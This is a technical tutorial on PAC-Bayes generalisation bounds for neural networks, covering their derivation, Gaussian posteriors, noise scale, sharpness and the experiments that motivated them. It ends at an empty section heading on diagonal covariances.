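# PAC-Bayes bounds on the generalisation of neural networks and their use as a sharpness measure

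## What does a generalisation bound promise, and why is one hard to get for neural networks?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network fits a set of examples. The network is useful only if it also does well on new examples, an ability called generalisation. A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the error that a trained network, or any other learned rule, will make on new examples. It is calculated from the training data and the rule itself, without using any new examples.

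PAC-Bayes bounds are one family of these limits. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the bounds' comparison of a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data with one chosen after. They drew attention in deep learning in 2017, when they gave non-trivial limits for networks with many more weights than training examples. The bounds depend partly on how much random noise the trained weights can absorb before the fit to the data suffers. This noise tolerance is a form of what the field calls sharpness, and researchers have used it as a score to compare networks.

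### Error, loss and the gap

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to each input. Its training error is the share of the m labelled training examples that it gets wrong. Its test error is the share it would get wrong on average over new examples from the same source. Nobody knows the source exactly, so researchers estimate the test error on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error.

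Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a loss on small random batches of examples. This requires a smooth loss. The number of mistakes is unsuitable because it stays constant under tiny changes of the weights and then jumps, which gives the algorithm no slope to follow. For a problem with two labels, +1 and −1, Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−ŷy)) / ln 2, where ŷ is the network's output and y the correct label. The loss is 0.18 for an output of magnitude 2 with the right sign, 1 for an output of 0, and 3.07 for an output of magnitude 2 with the wrong sign.

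This loss never falls below the count, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so a small average loss means a small training error. But a network can make no mistakes on its training examples and still have a loss that further training would lower. This difference matters for sharpness because some sharpness measures track the error and others track the loss.

### What the probability covers

A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on the test error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user picks δ, say 0.05. The probability is over the draw of the training data, so for any one data set the limit is either true or false. Langford's (2005) *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* therefore treats these results as classical confidence intervals. If a thousand laboratories each collected m examples from the same source and computed the limit with δ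 = 0.05, on average at most 50 would get a false one, and none could tell from its own data whether it was among them.

The guarantee also assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from one source and that new examples come from the same source. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a language model that is trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to tweets. Both are in English, but no bound computed on the newspaper text covers the tweets.

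A generalisation bound is vacuous if it is no better than a limit anyone could state without looking at the data. For example, a bound of 130% on the test error holds for every classifier, but it is useless because the error can never exceed 100%.

### The price of choosing

Suppose m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, and someone hands over a classifier that they picked without seeing the 1,000 examples. It gets 50 of them wrong, a training error of 5%. Each example is then like the toss of a biased coin whose bias is the unknown test error, and a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how misleading 1,000 tosses can be. The probability that the test error exceeds the training error by more than s is at most e^(−2ms²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives

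test error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

The square root comes to 3.9 percentage points here, so the limit is 8.9%.

Learning does not work this way, because the learner looks at the examples first and then picks. Seldin compares it to sending an archer to a competition after one trial shot each: the more archers turn up, the likelier it is that the best shot was luck. In the arithmetic, any one of M candidates may mislead with probability e^(−2ms²), so the chance that at least one of them does is at most M times as large. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, carries this through to a limit that holds for all M candidates at once, and therefore for whichever one the learner selects:

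test error ≤ training error + √( ln(M/δ) / (2m) ).

With a thousand candidates, the limit in the example rises from 8.9% to 12.0%, and with a million it rises to 14.2%. The limit depends on M only through its logarithm, so a moderate amount of choice raises it only a little.

Choosing among too many candidates still leads to poor generalisation. In Seldin's example, a learner tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the learner sees n of them, and the candidates include every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to IDs. One candidate always fits the sample perfectly. But the sample contains no information about the other students, who make up at least half of the total, so this candidate's test error is on average at least 25%, while its training error is zero.

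### Why counting weights fails

A network with d weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2^(32d) possible settings, so ln M is about 22d. Take m = 55,000, the number of training images that Dziugaite and Roy used from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With no training mistakes and δ = 0.05, the limit above reaches 100%, and so stops being informative, at just under 5,000 weights. Dziugaite and Roy's smallest network had 326,000 weights, which gives a limit of 810%.

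Counting weight settings is crude, since many different settings give nearly the same classifier. The classical refinement is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, illustrate it with straight lines in the plane. A line can separate three points (not all in a row) however we label them, but no four points allow this, so the dimension is 3. VC dimension need not follow the number of parameters. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, give the example of the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

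For the networks in question, though, the VC dimension does grow with the number of weights, and it exceeds that number. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that for W weights in L layers the dimension lies between constant multiples of WL·log(W/L) and WL·log W. This covers networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass a positive input on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Dziugaite and Roy reported the resulting figures beside their own bounds. For networks of 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, the VC dimension was between 26 million and 187 million, compared with 55,000 training images.

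Those figures are upper bounds on the dimension, so they cannot show on their own that the dimension is large. But Dziugaite and Roy put the lower bound at roughly the number of weights, and a variation on the birthday example shows why that rules out a useful limit based on the class alone. Suppose a class can label V points in every possible way, and the data source draws evenly from those V points. After m draws, at least V − m points remain unseen. The class contains a classifier that is right on every seen point and wrong on every unseen one, so its training error is zero and its test error is at least 1 − m/V. A limit that depends only on the class, and holds for every source, must cover that classifier too. With V = 326,000 and m = 55,000, the limit cannot go below 83%. According to Dziugaite and Roy, 72 units in the first layer are already enough to make such bounds vacuous on MNIST.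 Each unit has a weight for each of the 784 pixels, for a total of 56,448 weights.

The classical approach might still be defended if gradient descent only ever reaches a small, well-behaved subset of the classifiers the network can represent. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a convolutional network with 1,649,402 weights twice on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with every label replaced by a random one. The network, the optimiser and its settings were the same in both runs.

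| Labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0% | 14.25% |
| Random | 0% | 90.22% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 90% error, so the second network had memorised 50,000 meaningless labels and learned nothing else. Training took only a small constant factor longer. Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger network with random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes. It fitted 95.2% of those labels, although they had not tuned anything for the purpose.

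Both CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, number of examples and training error. Any bound that depends only on these has the same value for both networks, and because it must hold for the one trained on random labels, it must allow about 90% test error for the other too. Considering only the networks that gradient descent can reach does not help, because gradient descent reached the memorising network. The usual restraints on training do not explain the difference in test error either. The true-label run in the table used none of them, and adding random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced its test error only from 14.25% to 10.95%.

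This is consistent with the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a guarantee over all sources requires a class with small capacity, but a predictor can do well without such a guarantee. The experiment rules out an explanation that treats all networks of one architecture alike. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) lists what a better measure of complexity would have to do. It should be lower for the network trained on true labels than for the one trained on random labels. It should fall when extra hidden units reduce the test error, as they often do, unlike a count of weights, which rises. Among networks that all fit the training data perfectly, it should be lower for those that generalise better.

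### Judging a cloud of weights

Multiplying the risk by M amounts to splitting the allowance δ equally among the candidates, but the split can be unequal. Langford gives each classifier c a share P(c), where the shares add up to 1 and the user fixes them before seeing the training data. The term ln M then becomes ln(1/P(c)), which is 0.69 for a classifier with a share of one half and 13.8 for one with a share of one millionth. The limit now depends on which classifier training selected, so two networks of the same architecture can have different limits.

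In Langford's weather-forecasting example, the rule "it never rains" is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If those days were not used to choose the rule, its true error lies between 26% and 50% (with δ = 0.1 for the two ends together). If they were used, but the user gave the rule a weight of 0.1 before seeing them, the interval widens only to 22–54%.

This scheme fails when weights vary continuously. A distribution spread smoothly over all weight settings gives any single setting a probability of zero, which makes the term ln(1/P(c)) infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the problem by evaluating a range of settings around the trained one, which requires two distributions.

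The prior, P, is a distribution over weights that the user fixes before seeing the training data. The bound holds for any such P, which need not express anyone's beliefs. The posterior, Q, is a distribution over weights that may depend on the training data in any way and need not come from Bayes' rule. For a neural network, Q is typically centred on the trained weights. The bound applies to a stochastic network that draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction, so its training and test errors are averages over Q. The bound therefore does not directly cover the single network that training produced.

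The charge for choosing Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over weights w drawn from Q, of ln( Q(w) / P(w) ),

where Q(w) and P(w) are probabilities, or densities if the weights are continuous. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. The finite case shows what it does. Let P be spread evenly over a million classifiers. If Q sits on one of them, the divergence is ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, exactly the old price. If Q is spread evenly over a thousand of them it is 6.9, and over half a million, 0.69. A learner who commits to less pays less.

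A PAC-Bayes bound is valid for every prior P, but it is small only if P happens to place enough of its mass where training ends up. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this objection to PAC-Bayes bounds that give smaller values for compressible networks. They argue that these bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are simple under the chosen prior, which depends on the learning problem, so the theorem alone does not explain why networks generalise. The same objection applies to other priors.

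Widening Q, the cloud of weight settings around the trained weights, reduces its divergence from the prior as long as Q is no wider than the prior. But a wider Q also includes settings further from the trained weights, and some of those may classify the training examples badly. How wide Q can be without raising the training error much depends on the shape of the training loss around the trained weights. In a flat minimum, shifting the weights by a fair amount hardly raises the loss, whereas in a sharp minimum a small shift raises it a great deal. A network in a flat minimum can therefore have a wider Q, and so a smaller divergence, for the same training error.

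## How is the PAC-Bayes bound derived?

The trade-off between a wide posterior and a low training error comes from a single inequality, whose proof needs little more than averages and logarithms. Let h be one complete setting of the weights, or hypothesis, with training error r(h) on the m examples and test error R(h). For a posterior Q, the stochastic network's training error r(Q) and test error R(Q) are the averages of r(h) and R(h) over weights h drawn from Q.

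The theorem compares the two errors through the KL divergence between two biased coins, which has its own lower-case symbol:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

It is zero when q = p and grows as p moves away from q. For example, kl(0.05‖0.10) is 0.017 and kl(0.05‖0.20) is 0.094. Now fix a prior P before seeing the data, and let m be at least 8. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

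kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

This version, which Alquier adopts, comes from Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. The proof below follows the order of steps in McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (2003). Maurer introduces the posterior earlier and gets the same result.

### One fixed hypothesis

Take a hypothesis h chosen without reference to the data, and write R for its test error. The number of mistakes k that it makes on m examples behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin with bias R. The probability of exactly k mistakes is C(m,k) · R^k · (1 − R)^(m−k), where C(m,k) counts the ways to choose k examples out of m. The proof needs the average, over all possible training sets, of exp(m·kl(r(h)‖R)). This quantity is 1 when the training error equals the test error and becomes enormous when the two are far apart. Putting k/m for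 the training error in the definition of kl gives

exp( m·kl(k/m‖R) ) = (k/m)^k · (1 − k/m)^(m−k) / ( R^k · (1 − R)^(m−k) ).

The denominator also appears in the probability of k mistakes, so it cancels when the two are multiplied. The average is therefore

the sum, for k from 0 to m, of C(m,k) · (k/m)^k · (1 − k/m)^(m−k).

The sum does not depend on the unknown test error R. With m = 2, for example, it is 2.5 whatever R is. If R is 10%, the hypothesis makes no mistakes with probability 0.81, one with probability 0.18 and two with probability 0.01. The corresponding exponentials are 1/0.81, 2.78 and 100. Multiplying each probability by its exponential gives 1, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2.5.

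Each term of the sum is the probability that a coin of bias k/m shows exactly k heads in m tosses, so no term exceeds 1 and the sum is at most m + 1. Maurer uses Stirling's approximation for factorials to prove that the sum lies between √m and 2√m when m is at least 8. For m = 1,000, the simple argument gives an upper limit of 1,001 and Maurer's gives about 63.

Because this average is at most 63, badly misleading training sets must be rare. For a training set with m·kl = 20, the quantity being averaged is e^20, about 485 million. Such sets therefore have a total probability of at most 63 in 485 million, or about one in eight million.

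Maurer also proves the limit of 2√m for any loss between 0 and 1, because replacing each example's loss with a coin toss of the same mean can only raise the average of the exponential. The logistic loss has no upper limit, so this theorem does not cover it directly.

### Averaging over the prior

The limit of 2√m holds for every hypothesis, so it also holds for an average over hypotheses drawn from P. Write S for the training set, and define

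A(S) = the average, over h drawn from P, of exp( m·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ).

So far we have averaged over training sets first and hypotheses second. Reversing the order gives the same result, just as a table has the same total whether we add it up by rows or by columns. The average of A(S) over all training sets is therefore at most 2√m.

The swap requires P to be the same distribution for every training set. In the birthday example, suppose someone looks at the sample and then puts all of the prior's weight on the rule that reproduces it. That rule has zero training error and an average test error of at least 25%. The average of the exponential is then at least (1/0.75)^m. With 100 students in the sample, this is about 3 trillion, whereas the limit for a legitimate prior is 20. (Researchers do learn priors from data, but they set aside separate examples for this or accept an extra term in the bound.)

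### Markov's inequality

A(S) is never negative. If it exceeded 2√m/δ on more than a share δ of training sets, those sets alone would push its average above 2√m. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

A(S) ≤ 2√m/δ.

For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1,265. Maurer identifies this as the loosest step of the proof.

A(S) depends only on the training set and the prior, not on the posterior Q. The probability δ covers a single event, that the training set makes A(S) too large. If that event does not occur, the remaining algebra in the proof holds for every Q.

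### From the prior to any posterior

A(S) is an average over the prior, but the networks of interest lie where training ended, and the prior usually gives that region little weight. The change-of-measure inequality connects the two. For any function f of the hypothesis and any posterior Q,

(average of f over Q) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of e^f over P ).

To prove it, start with a finite list of hypotheses to which both distributions give positive weight. The average of e^f over P is the sum of P(h)·e^f(h). Multiply and divide each term by Q(h). The sum becomes an average over Q:

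average of e^f over P = average over Q of exp( f(h) − ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ).

The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The average of the exponent over Q is the average of f minus KL(Q‖P), and taking logarithms gives the result. For continuous weights, integrals replace the sums. Hypotheses to which Q gives no weight can only increase the left-hand side. If Q gives weight where P gives none, KL(Q‖P) is infinite and the inequality holds trivially.

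A case with two hypotheses illustrates the inequality. Let P give each a weight of one half, and let f be 0 on the first and 2 on the second. The logarithm of the average of e^f over P is then 1.43. If the posterior Q puts all its weight on the second hypothesis, the average of f over Q is 2 and KL(Q‖P) is ln 2 = 0.69, so the average is below the bound of 0.69 + 1.43 = 2.12. If Q instead puts 88% of its weight on the second hypothesis, both sides equal 1.76. Alquier, who traces the inequality to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general, shows that equality always occurs when Q is proportional to P·e^f. No term smaller than KL(Q‖P) could therefore work for every f and Q.

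Now let f(h) be m·kl(r(h)‖R(h)). The average of e^f over P is then exactly A(S). Unless the training set is a bad one, every Q satisfies

m · (average over Q of kl(r(h)‖R(h))) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ).

### Jensen's inequality again

The left-hand side is an average of divergences, while the theorem concerns the divergence between two averages. The function kl is convex in its two arguments taken together, so Jensen's inequality gives

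kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ average over Q of kl( r(h) ‖ R(h) ).

For instance, Q might put equal weight on two networks, one with 0% training error and 20% test error, and the other with 10% training error and 10% test error. The average divergence between training and test error is then 0.112, while the divergence between the average errors, kl(0.05‖0.15), is 0.051.

The convexity of kl(q‖p) follows from the change-of-measure inequality. Applying the inequality to two outcomes, "mistake" and "no mistake", with f equal to a number t for a mistake and 0 otherwise, gives kl(q‖p) ≥ tq − ln(1 − p + p·e^t). The best choice of t makes the two sides equal, so kl(q‖p) is the maximum of the right-hand side over t. For any fixed t, the right-hand side is jointly convex in q and p, and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

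Dividing by m completes the proof.

### The kl form and the square-root form

If c is the theorem's right-hand side, the upper bound on the test error is the largest p for which kl(r(Q)‖p) ≤ c. This p has no simple formula in general, but Newton's method finds it quickly. When the training error is zero, kl(0‖p) = ln(1/(1 − p)), so the bound is 1 − e^(−c).

A looser version avoids the search. Pinsker's inequality, 2(q − p)² ≤ kl(q‖p), turns the theorem into

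R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / (2m) ).

The gap between the two forms depends strongly on the training error, as these limits for c = 0.1 show:

| Training error of Q | Limit from the kl form | Limit from the square-root form |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 22.4% |
| 10% | 28.2% | 32.4% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 72.4% |

At zero training error, the kl form gives a limit of about c and the square-root form gives √(c/2), so the ratio between them grows as c shrinks. The square-root limit is about 2.4 times the kl limit at c = 0.1 and about 7 times at c = 0.01, where the limits are 7.1% and 1.0%. If KL(Q‖P) stays constant as m grows, the kl limit shrinks roughly like 1/m and the square-root limit only like 1/√m. Alquier stresses this difference for neural networks because they often classify their training data perfectly.

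The square-root form relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for mistakes as variable as the tosses of a fair coin, but a hypothesis that rarely errs has a much steadier mistake count. The kl form uses the exact binomial probabilities, so it can be considerably tighter when the training error is small, as Seeger (2002) notes in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*. Dziugaite and Roy still minimised the square-root form when they adjusted Q by gradient descent, because the kl form is too flat to give a useful slope when c is large.

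The classifier in the earlier example had a 5% training error on 1,000 examples and was chosen from a million candidates. With δ = 0.05, splitting δ equally among the candidates gave an upper bound of 14.2% on its true error. If P is uniform over the candidates and Q puts all its weight on the chosen classifier, KL(Q‖P) is 13.8. The square-root form of the PAC-Bayes bound then gives 15.2%, slightly worse because of the extra ln(2√m) term, and the kl form gives 10.7%.

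### Versions of the theorem

McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes theorems in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), after John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson had published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997. McAllester wanted to use an informative prior, as in Bayesian statistics, without requiring that the prior be true. The early result for stochastic classifiers covered only posteriors formed by restricting the prior to a subset of the hypotheses and renormalising it. McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) extended it to arbitrary posteriors. In the 2003 journal version, McAllester credits Robert Schapire with the idea that led directly to the square-root theorem.

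Seeger attributes the kl form to a 2001 report by John Langford and Seeger. Maurer then cut the logarithmic term roughly in half by proving the 2√m limit. The papers' bounds therefore have the same structure but different constants. The last column below gives the amount added to KL(Q‖P) for m = 55,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Version | Form | Right-hand side | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester | square root | √( (KL + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2) / (2m − 1) ) | 15.9 |
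| Seeger | kl | ( KL + ln((m + 1)/δ) ) / m | 13.9 |
| Dziugaite and Roy | kl | ( KL + ln(m/δ) ) / (m − 1) | 13.9 |
| Maurer | kl | ( KL + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m | 9.1 |

Using the simple limit of m + 1 in the proof gives Seeger's constant. The choice of constant can matter for small problems. In Maurer's example with 10,000 examples, a better constant reduces an older bound's probability of failure from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10,000, at the same numerical value. The choice hardly matters for large networks. With 55,000 examples and no training mistakes, a 20% bound on the error allows a KL(Q‖P) of about 12,000, so a saving of five or seven is negligible.

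The bound seems hard to improve much further with this line of proof. Because Maurer's lower limit is √m, removing the logarithm of m would take a completely different argument. Alquier reports that the proof also works with any other convex function in place of kl, but that none seems to give a smaller bound on average, apart from the logarithmic term.

### What holds for all posteriors at once

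With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every posterior Q at once. Training chooses Q after the data arrive, so a bound that held only for a single Q fixed in advance would not cover the trained network. Because the bound covers every Q, a user can train a network, try a thousand noise scales around it and keep the one with the lowest bound, without any correction for the search. The prior and δ must be fixed before seeing the training data, and anyone who adjusts the prior's width afterwards has to correct the bound for that choice.

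For the square-root form with finitely many hypotheses, McAllester proved that the posterior Q that makes the limit smallest gives each h a weight proportional to P(h)·e^(−β·r(h)), for some number β. This resembles Bayes' rule, with low training error taking the place of high likelihood. Computing this distribution for a neural network is infeasible in practice, so Dziugaite and Roy searched among Gaussian distributions instead.

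Two other results bound the error of predictors related to the stochastic network, though neither covers the network whose weights are at the centre of Q. Seeger points out that when a majority vote over Q is wrong, networks with at least half of the probability under Q are wrong too, so the vote's test error is at most 2R(Q). Alquier gives a bound for one network h drawn once from Q and then kept, in which the logarithm of Q(h)/P(h) replaces KL(Q‖P).

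### Why a single network needs noise

If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)). Apart from an additional logarithmic term, the theorem then reduces to the union bound that gives each hypothesis a share P(h) of the allowed failure probability. Van Erven's *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) accordingly presents PAC-Bayes as a continuous version of the union bound. The ordinary union bound is loose when many hypotheses behave almost identically, because it adds up their failure probabilities as if they were separate. A posterior spread over all of them has a smaller KL(Q‖P) than one concentrated on a single hypothesis.

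For continuous weights under a smooth prior, this divergence is infinite for a single network, as it was with unequal shares. Langford, Seeger and Megiddo point out in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers* that it remains infinite for any finite collection of hypotheses. Their remedy is to replace each point in parameter space with a narrow distribution around it, which gives nearly the same classifier if small shifts in the parameters barely change the predictions.

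A simple prior shows how the size of the cloud affects the divergence. If the prior for one weight is uniform between −1 and 1, and the posterior is uniform over an interval of width s inside that range, the divergence is ln(2/s). This is 2.3 for a width of 0.2 and 4.6 for a width of 0.02, and it grows without limit as the interval shrinks to a point. If the weights are independent, their divergences add up. For the network with 326,000 weights, making every interval ten times narrower adds about 750,000 to KL(Q‖P), while a 20% limit allows a total of only about 12,000. To stay within 12,000, the intervals would have to cover a geometric mean of about 96% of the prior's range. Most weights would then have to vary almost as much as they do under the prior, without the training error rising much.

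## What does the bound become when prior and posterior are Gaussian?

With uniform distributions, each weight's contribution to the divergence depended on how much of the prior's range its interval covered. Researchers who apply the bound to neural networks usually choose Gaussian distributions instead, because the divergence then has a short formula. The posterior Q adds independent Gaussian noise to every trained weight, with the same standard deviation σ, called the noise scale. The prior P is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_P, centred on the random initial weights w₀, which usually lie much closer to the trained weights than zero does.

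### The divergence between two Gaussians

Take a single weight with initial value w₀ and trained value w. At a point x, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

ln( Q(x)/P(x) ) = ln(σ_P/σ) − (x − w)²/(2σ²) + (x − w₀)²/(2σ_P²).

KL(Q‖P) is the average of this expression over draws of x from Q. The first term is a constant. In the second, (x − w)² has an average of σ², so the whole term averages −1/2. In the third, x differs from w₀ by the noise plus the shift w − w₀. The noise averages zero, so the squared difference averages σ² + (w − w₀)². For one weight, therefore,

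KL = ln(σ_P/σ) + ( σ² + (w − w₀)² )/(2σ_P²) − 1/2.

The noise is independent across weights, so the divergences add up. The squared shifts sum to D², where D is the Euclidean distance between the trained and the initial weights. For d weights,

KL(Q‖P) = d·ln(σ_P/σ) + (dσ² + D²)/(2σ_P²) − d/2.

When the two scales are equal, the logarithm is zero and the noise term cancels d/2. What remains is

KL(Q‖P) = D²/(2σ²).

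The number of weights no longer appears explicitly, leaving only the distance D that training moves the weights, measured in units of the noise scale σ. Ignoring the small logarithmic term, the square-root form of the bound can be informative only if D/σ is below 2√m, where m is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, this limit is about 447 for a network of any size. Size still matters indirectly, because adding weights can increase both D and the error caused by the noise.

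### The best width for the prior

Equal scales are convenient but not optimal. Setting the derivative of the divergence with respect to σ_P² to zero gives

σ_P² = σ² + D²/d.

Measured from w₀, a draw from Q has an average squared distance of dσ² + D². The best prior is just wide enough for its own draws to lie equally far out. Substituting this value back into the formula gives

KL(Q‖P) = (d/2)·ln( 1 + D²/(dσ²) ).

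Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) derive the same expression in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, but with the prior centred at zero, so the length of w replaces D. Because ln(1 + x) never exceeds x, the expression is at most D²/(2σ²). The two are nearly equal when the typical change in a weight, D/√d, is small compared with the noise scale.

A badly chosen prior width makes the KL divergence large. Even if training had not moved the weights at all (D = 0), a prior twice as wide as the posterior would add 0.32 per weight, or about 318,000 for a million weights. An error of 10% in the width would add 8,500 and an error of 1% about 100, but nobody can guess σ_P that accurately before training.

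### Picking the prior's width after training

The best σ_P depends on D and σ, which are known only after training. The way round this is to fix a whole list of priors in advance. Dziugaite and Roy took the device from John Langford and Rich Caruana, who had used it on networks with two hidden units. Their list consists of the variances

σ_P² = 0.1 · e^(−j/100), for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

so that neighbouring variances differ by about 1%. The bound for the j-th prior receives its own failure probability, δ_j = 6δ/(π²j²). The sum of 1/j² over all j is π²/6, so these probabilities add up to δ. By the union bound, all the limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and the user may take whichever is smallest.

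Replacing δ with δ_j in the logarithm adds ln(π²j²/6), or about 2·ln j + 0.5, to KL(Q‖P). For a prior variance of 0.0026, j is 365 and the addition is 12.3. The best variance may also fall between two entries on the list, and rounding to the nearer one adds at most about 6 for a million weights. Foret and colleagues use a much finer list, in which neighbouring variances differ by a factor of e^(1/d). Rounding then adds at most 1/2 for any d, but j is larger, and the logarithm grows by up to 2·ln(6m + 3d), which is about 30 for a million weights and 50,000 examples. With either list, the total addition is negligible compared with a divergence in the thousands.

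The posterior's σ can be tuned after training without any correction to the bound. But the formula D²/(2σ²) assumes that the prior's σ_P equals σ, so using it with a tuned σ also tunes the prior, and the bound then needs a correction.

### The three parts of the bound

The training error of the noisy network is the training error at w plus whatever the noise adds. Neyshabur and colleagues call the second amount expected sharpness. With the best prior width, and leaving aside the small loss from rounding, the square-root form becomes

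test error of the noisy network ≤ training error at w + expected sharpness + √( ( (d/2)·ln(1 + D²/(dσ²)) + ln(2√m/δ_j) ) / (2m) ).

The last part is the complexity term. For the bound to be small, the network must fit its training examples, keep fitting them when noise disturbs every weight at once, and end up a short distance from w₀ relative to σ. Meeting one of these conditions is not enough. An untrained network has D = 0, so its complexity term is tiny at any noise scale, but its predictions are no better than chance.

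The choice of σ now determines the trade-off between a wide posterior and a low training error. Neyshabur and colleagues are wary of picking the σ that minimises the sum of the sharpness and divergence terms, because the theorem's way of combining them is loose. They prefer to vary σ and plot sharpness against divergence.

The expected sharpness is an average over infinitely many noisy networks, so it cannot be computed exactly. Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks from Q and replaced the measured average with an upper limit that holds with probability 99% over those draws. In their experiments, the limit was only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points above the measured average.

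Foret and colleagues extend the bound from the noisy network to w itself by assuming that adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not lower the test error on average. They expect this to hold at the end of training, but not for every setting of the weights.

### A worked example

As an example, a network has d = 1,000,000 weights, and training has moved them a distance of D = 10, so a typical weight has changed by 0.01. The training set has m = 50,000 examples, and δ is 0.05. The terms added for the list of priors are too small to affect the figures shown.

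| Noise scale σ | Length of the noise vector | KL, equal scales | KL, best σ_P | Complexity term, best σ_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 5,000 | 4,975 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 20,000 | 19,600 | 0.44 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 125,000 | 111,600 | 1.06 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 2,000,000 | 805,000 | 2.84 |

At σ = 0.05, the complexity term is about 0.45 with equal scales and 0.44 with the best prior. If the noisy network made no training errors, the square-root form would bound its test error at 44% and the kl form at 32%. Below a noise scale of about 0.021, the square-root form is vacuous whatever the training error. At σ = 0.005, choosing the best prior width cuts the divergence by more than half, but the kl form still gives a bound of 99.99999%.

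In the second row, a noise vector typically has length σ√d = 50, which is five times the distance that training covered. This length hardly varies from draw to draw. A tail bound that Foret and colleagues use puts it below 50.2 with a probability of more than 99%. The noisy networks therefore almost always lie in a thin shell of radius about 50 around w, and w₀ is well inside that shell.

This noise need not undo the training, because it is spread over a million directions. Its standard deviation along the line from w₀ to w is only 0.05, so the two centres are 200 standard deviations apart and the divergence is 200²/2 = 20,000. Still, the network has to withstand a great many small disturbances at once. The scale is realistic, as Dziugaite and Roy started their search at a prior variance of e^(−6), which corresponds to a σ_P of about 0.05. They had drawn the initial weights from a truncated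 Gaussian with a scale of 0.04, so noise of this size is at least as large as a typical initial weight.

### Giving each weight its own noise scale

A network may be very sensitive to some weights and indifferent to others, and a single σ has to suit the most delicate. The obvious remedy is a diagonal covariance, in which the noise remains independent but each weight has its own variance s_i. Dziugaite and Roy used this form in their search. If the prior keeps one common variance, the divergence is

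KL(Q‖P) = D²/(2σ_P²) + the sum over weights of ½·( s_i/σ_P² − 1 − ln(s_i/σ_P²) ).

A weight whose noise scale matches the prior's adds nothing to the sum. If its noise must be kept to a tenth of the prior's scale, it adds 1.8. About 11,000 such weights out of a million would therefore use up a limit of 20,000, leaving nothing for the distance term.

In practice, allowing a separate variance for each weight has helped surprisingly little. In a doctoral thesis at EPFL, *On Vacuous and Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pitas (2020) tested the parts of Dziugaite and Roy's method separately. The networks had two hidden layers, with 300 units each for MNIST and 200 each for CIFAR-10, and Pitas also tested versions of each data set with the ten classes merged into five and into two. On MNIST, moving the prior's centre from zero to the initial weights improved the bound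 a great deal, but optimising the separate variances gave little or no improvement over one common noise scale. On CIFAR-10, every version of the bound was vacuous.

The optimiser might have been at fault, so Pitas approximated the loss around w by a quadratic function and solved for the best variances directly. This improved the MNIST bounds by 5–10%. Choosing the best prior variances after seeing the data, which the theorem forbids, gained another 5–10%. The optimiser was therefore partly responsible for the failure, but even the bound with the forbidden prior variances stayed far from the test error. The thesis concludes that the diagonal form itself limits the bound.

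### What a diagonal covariance leaves out

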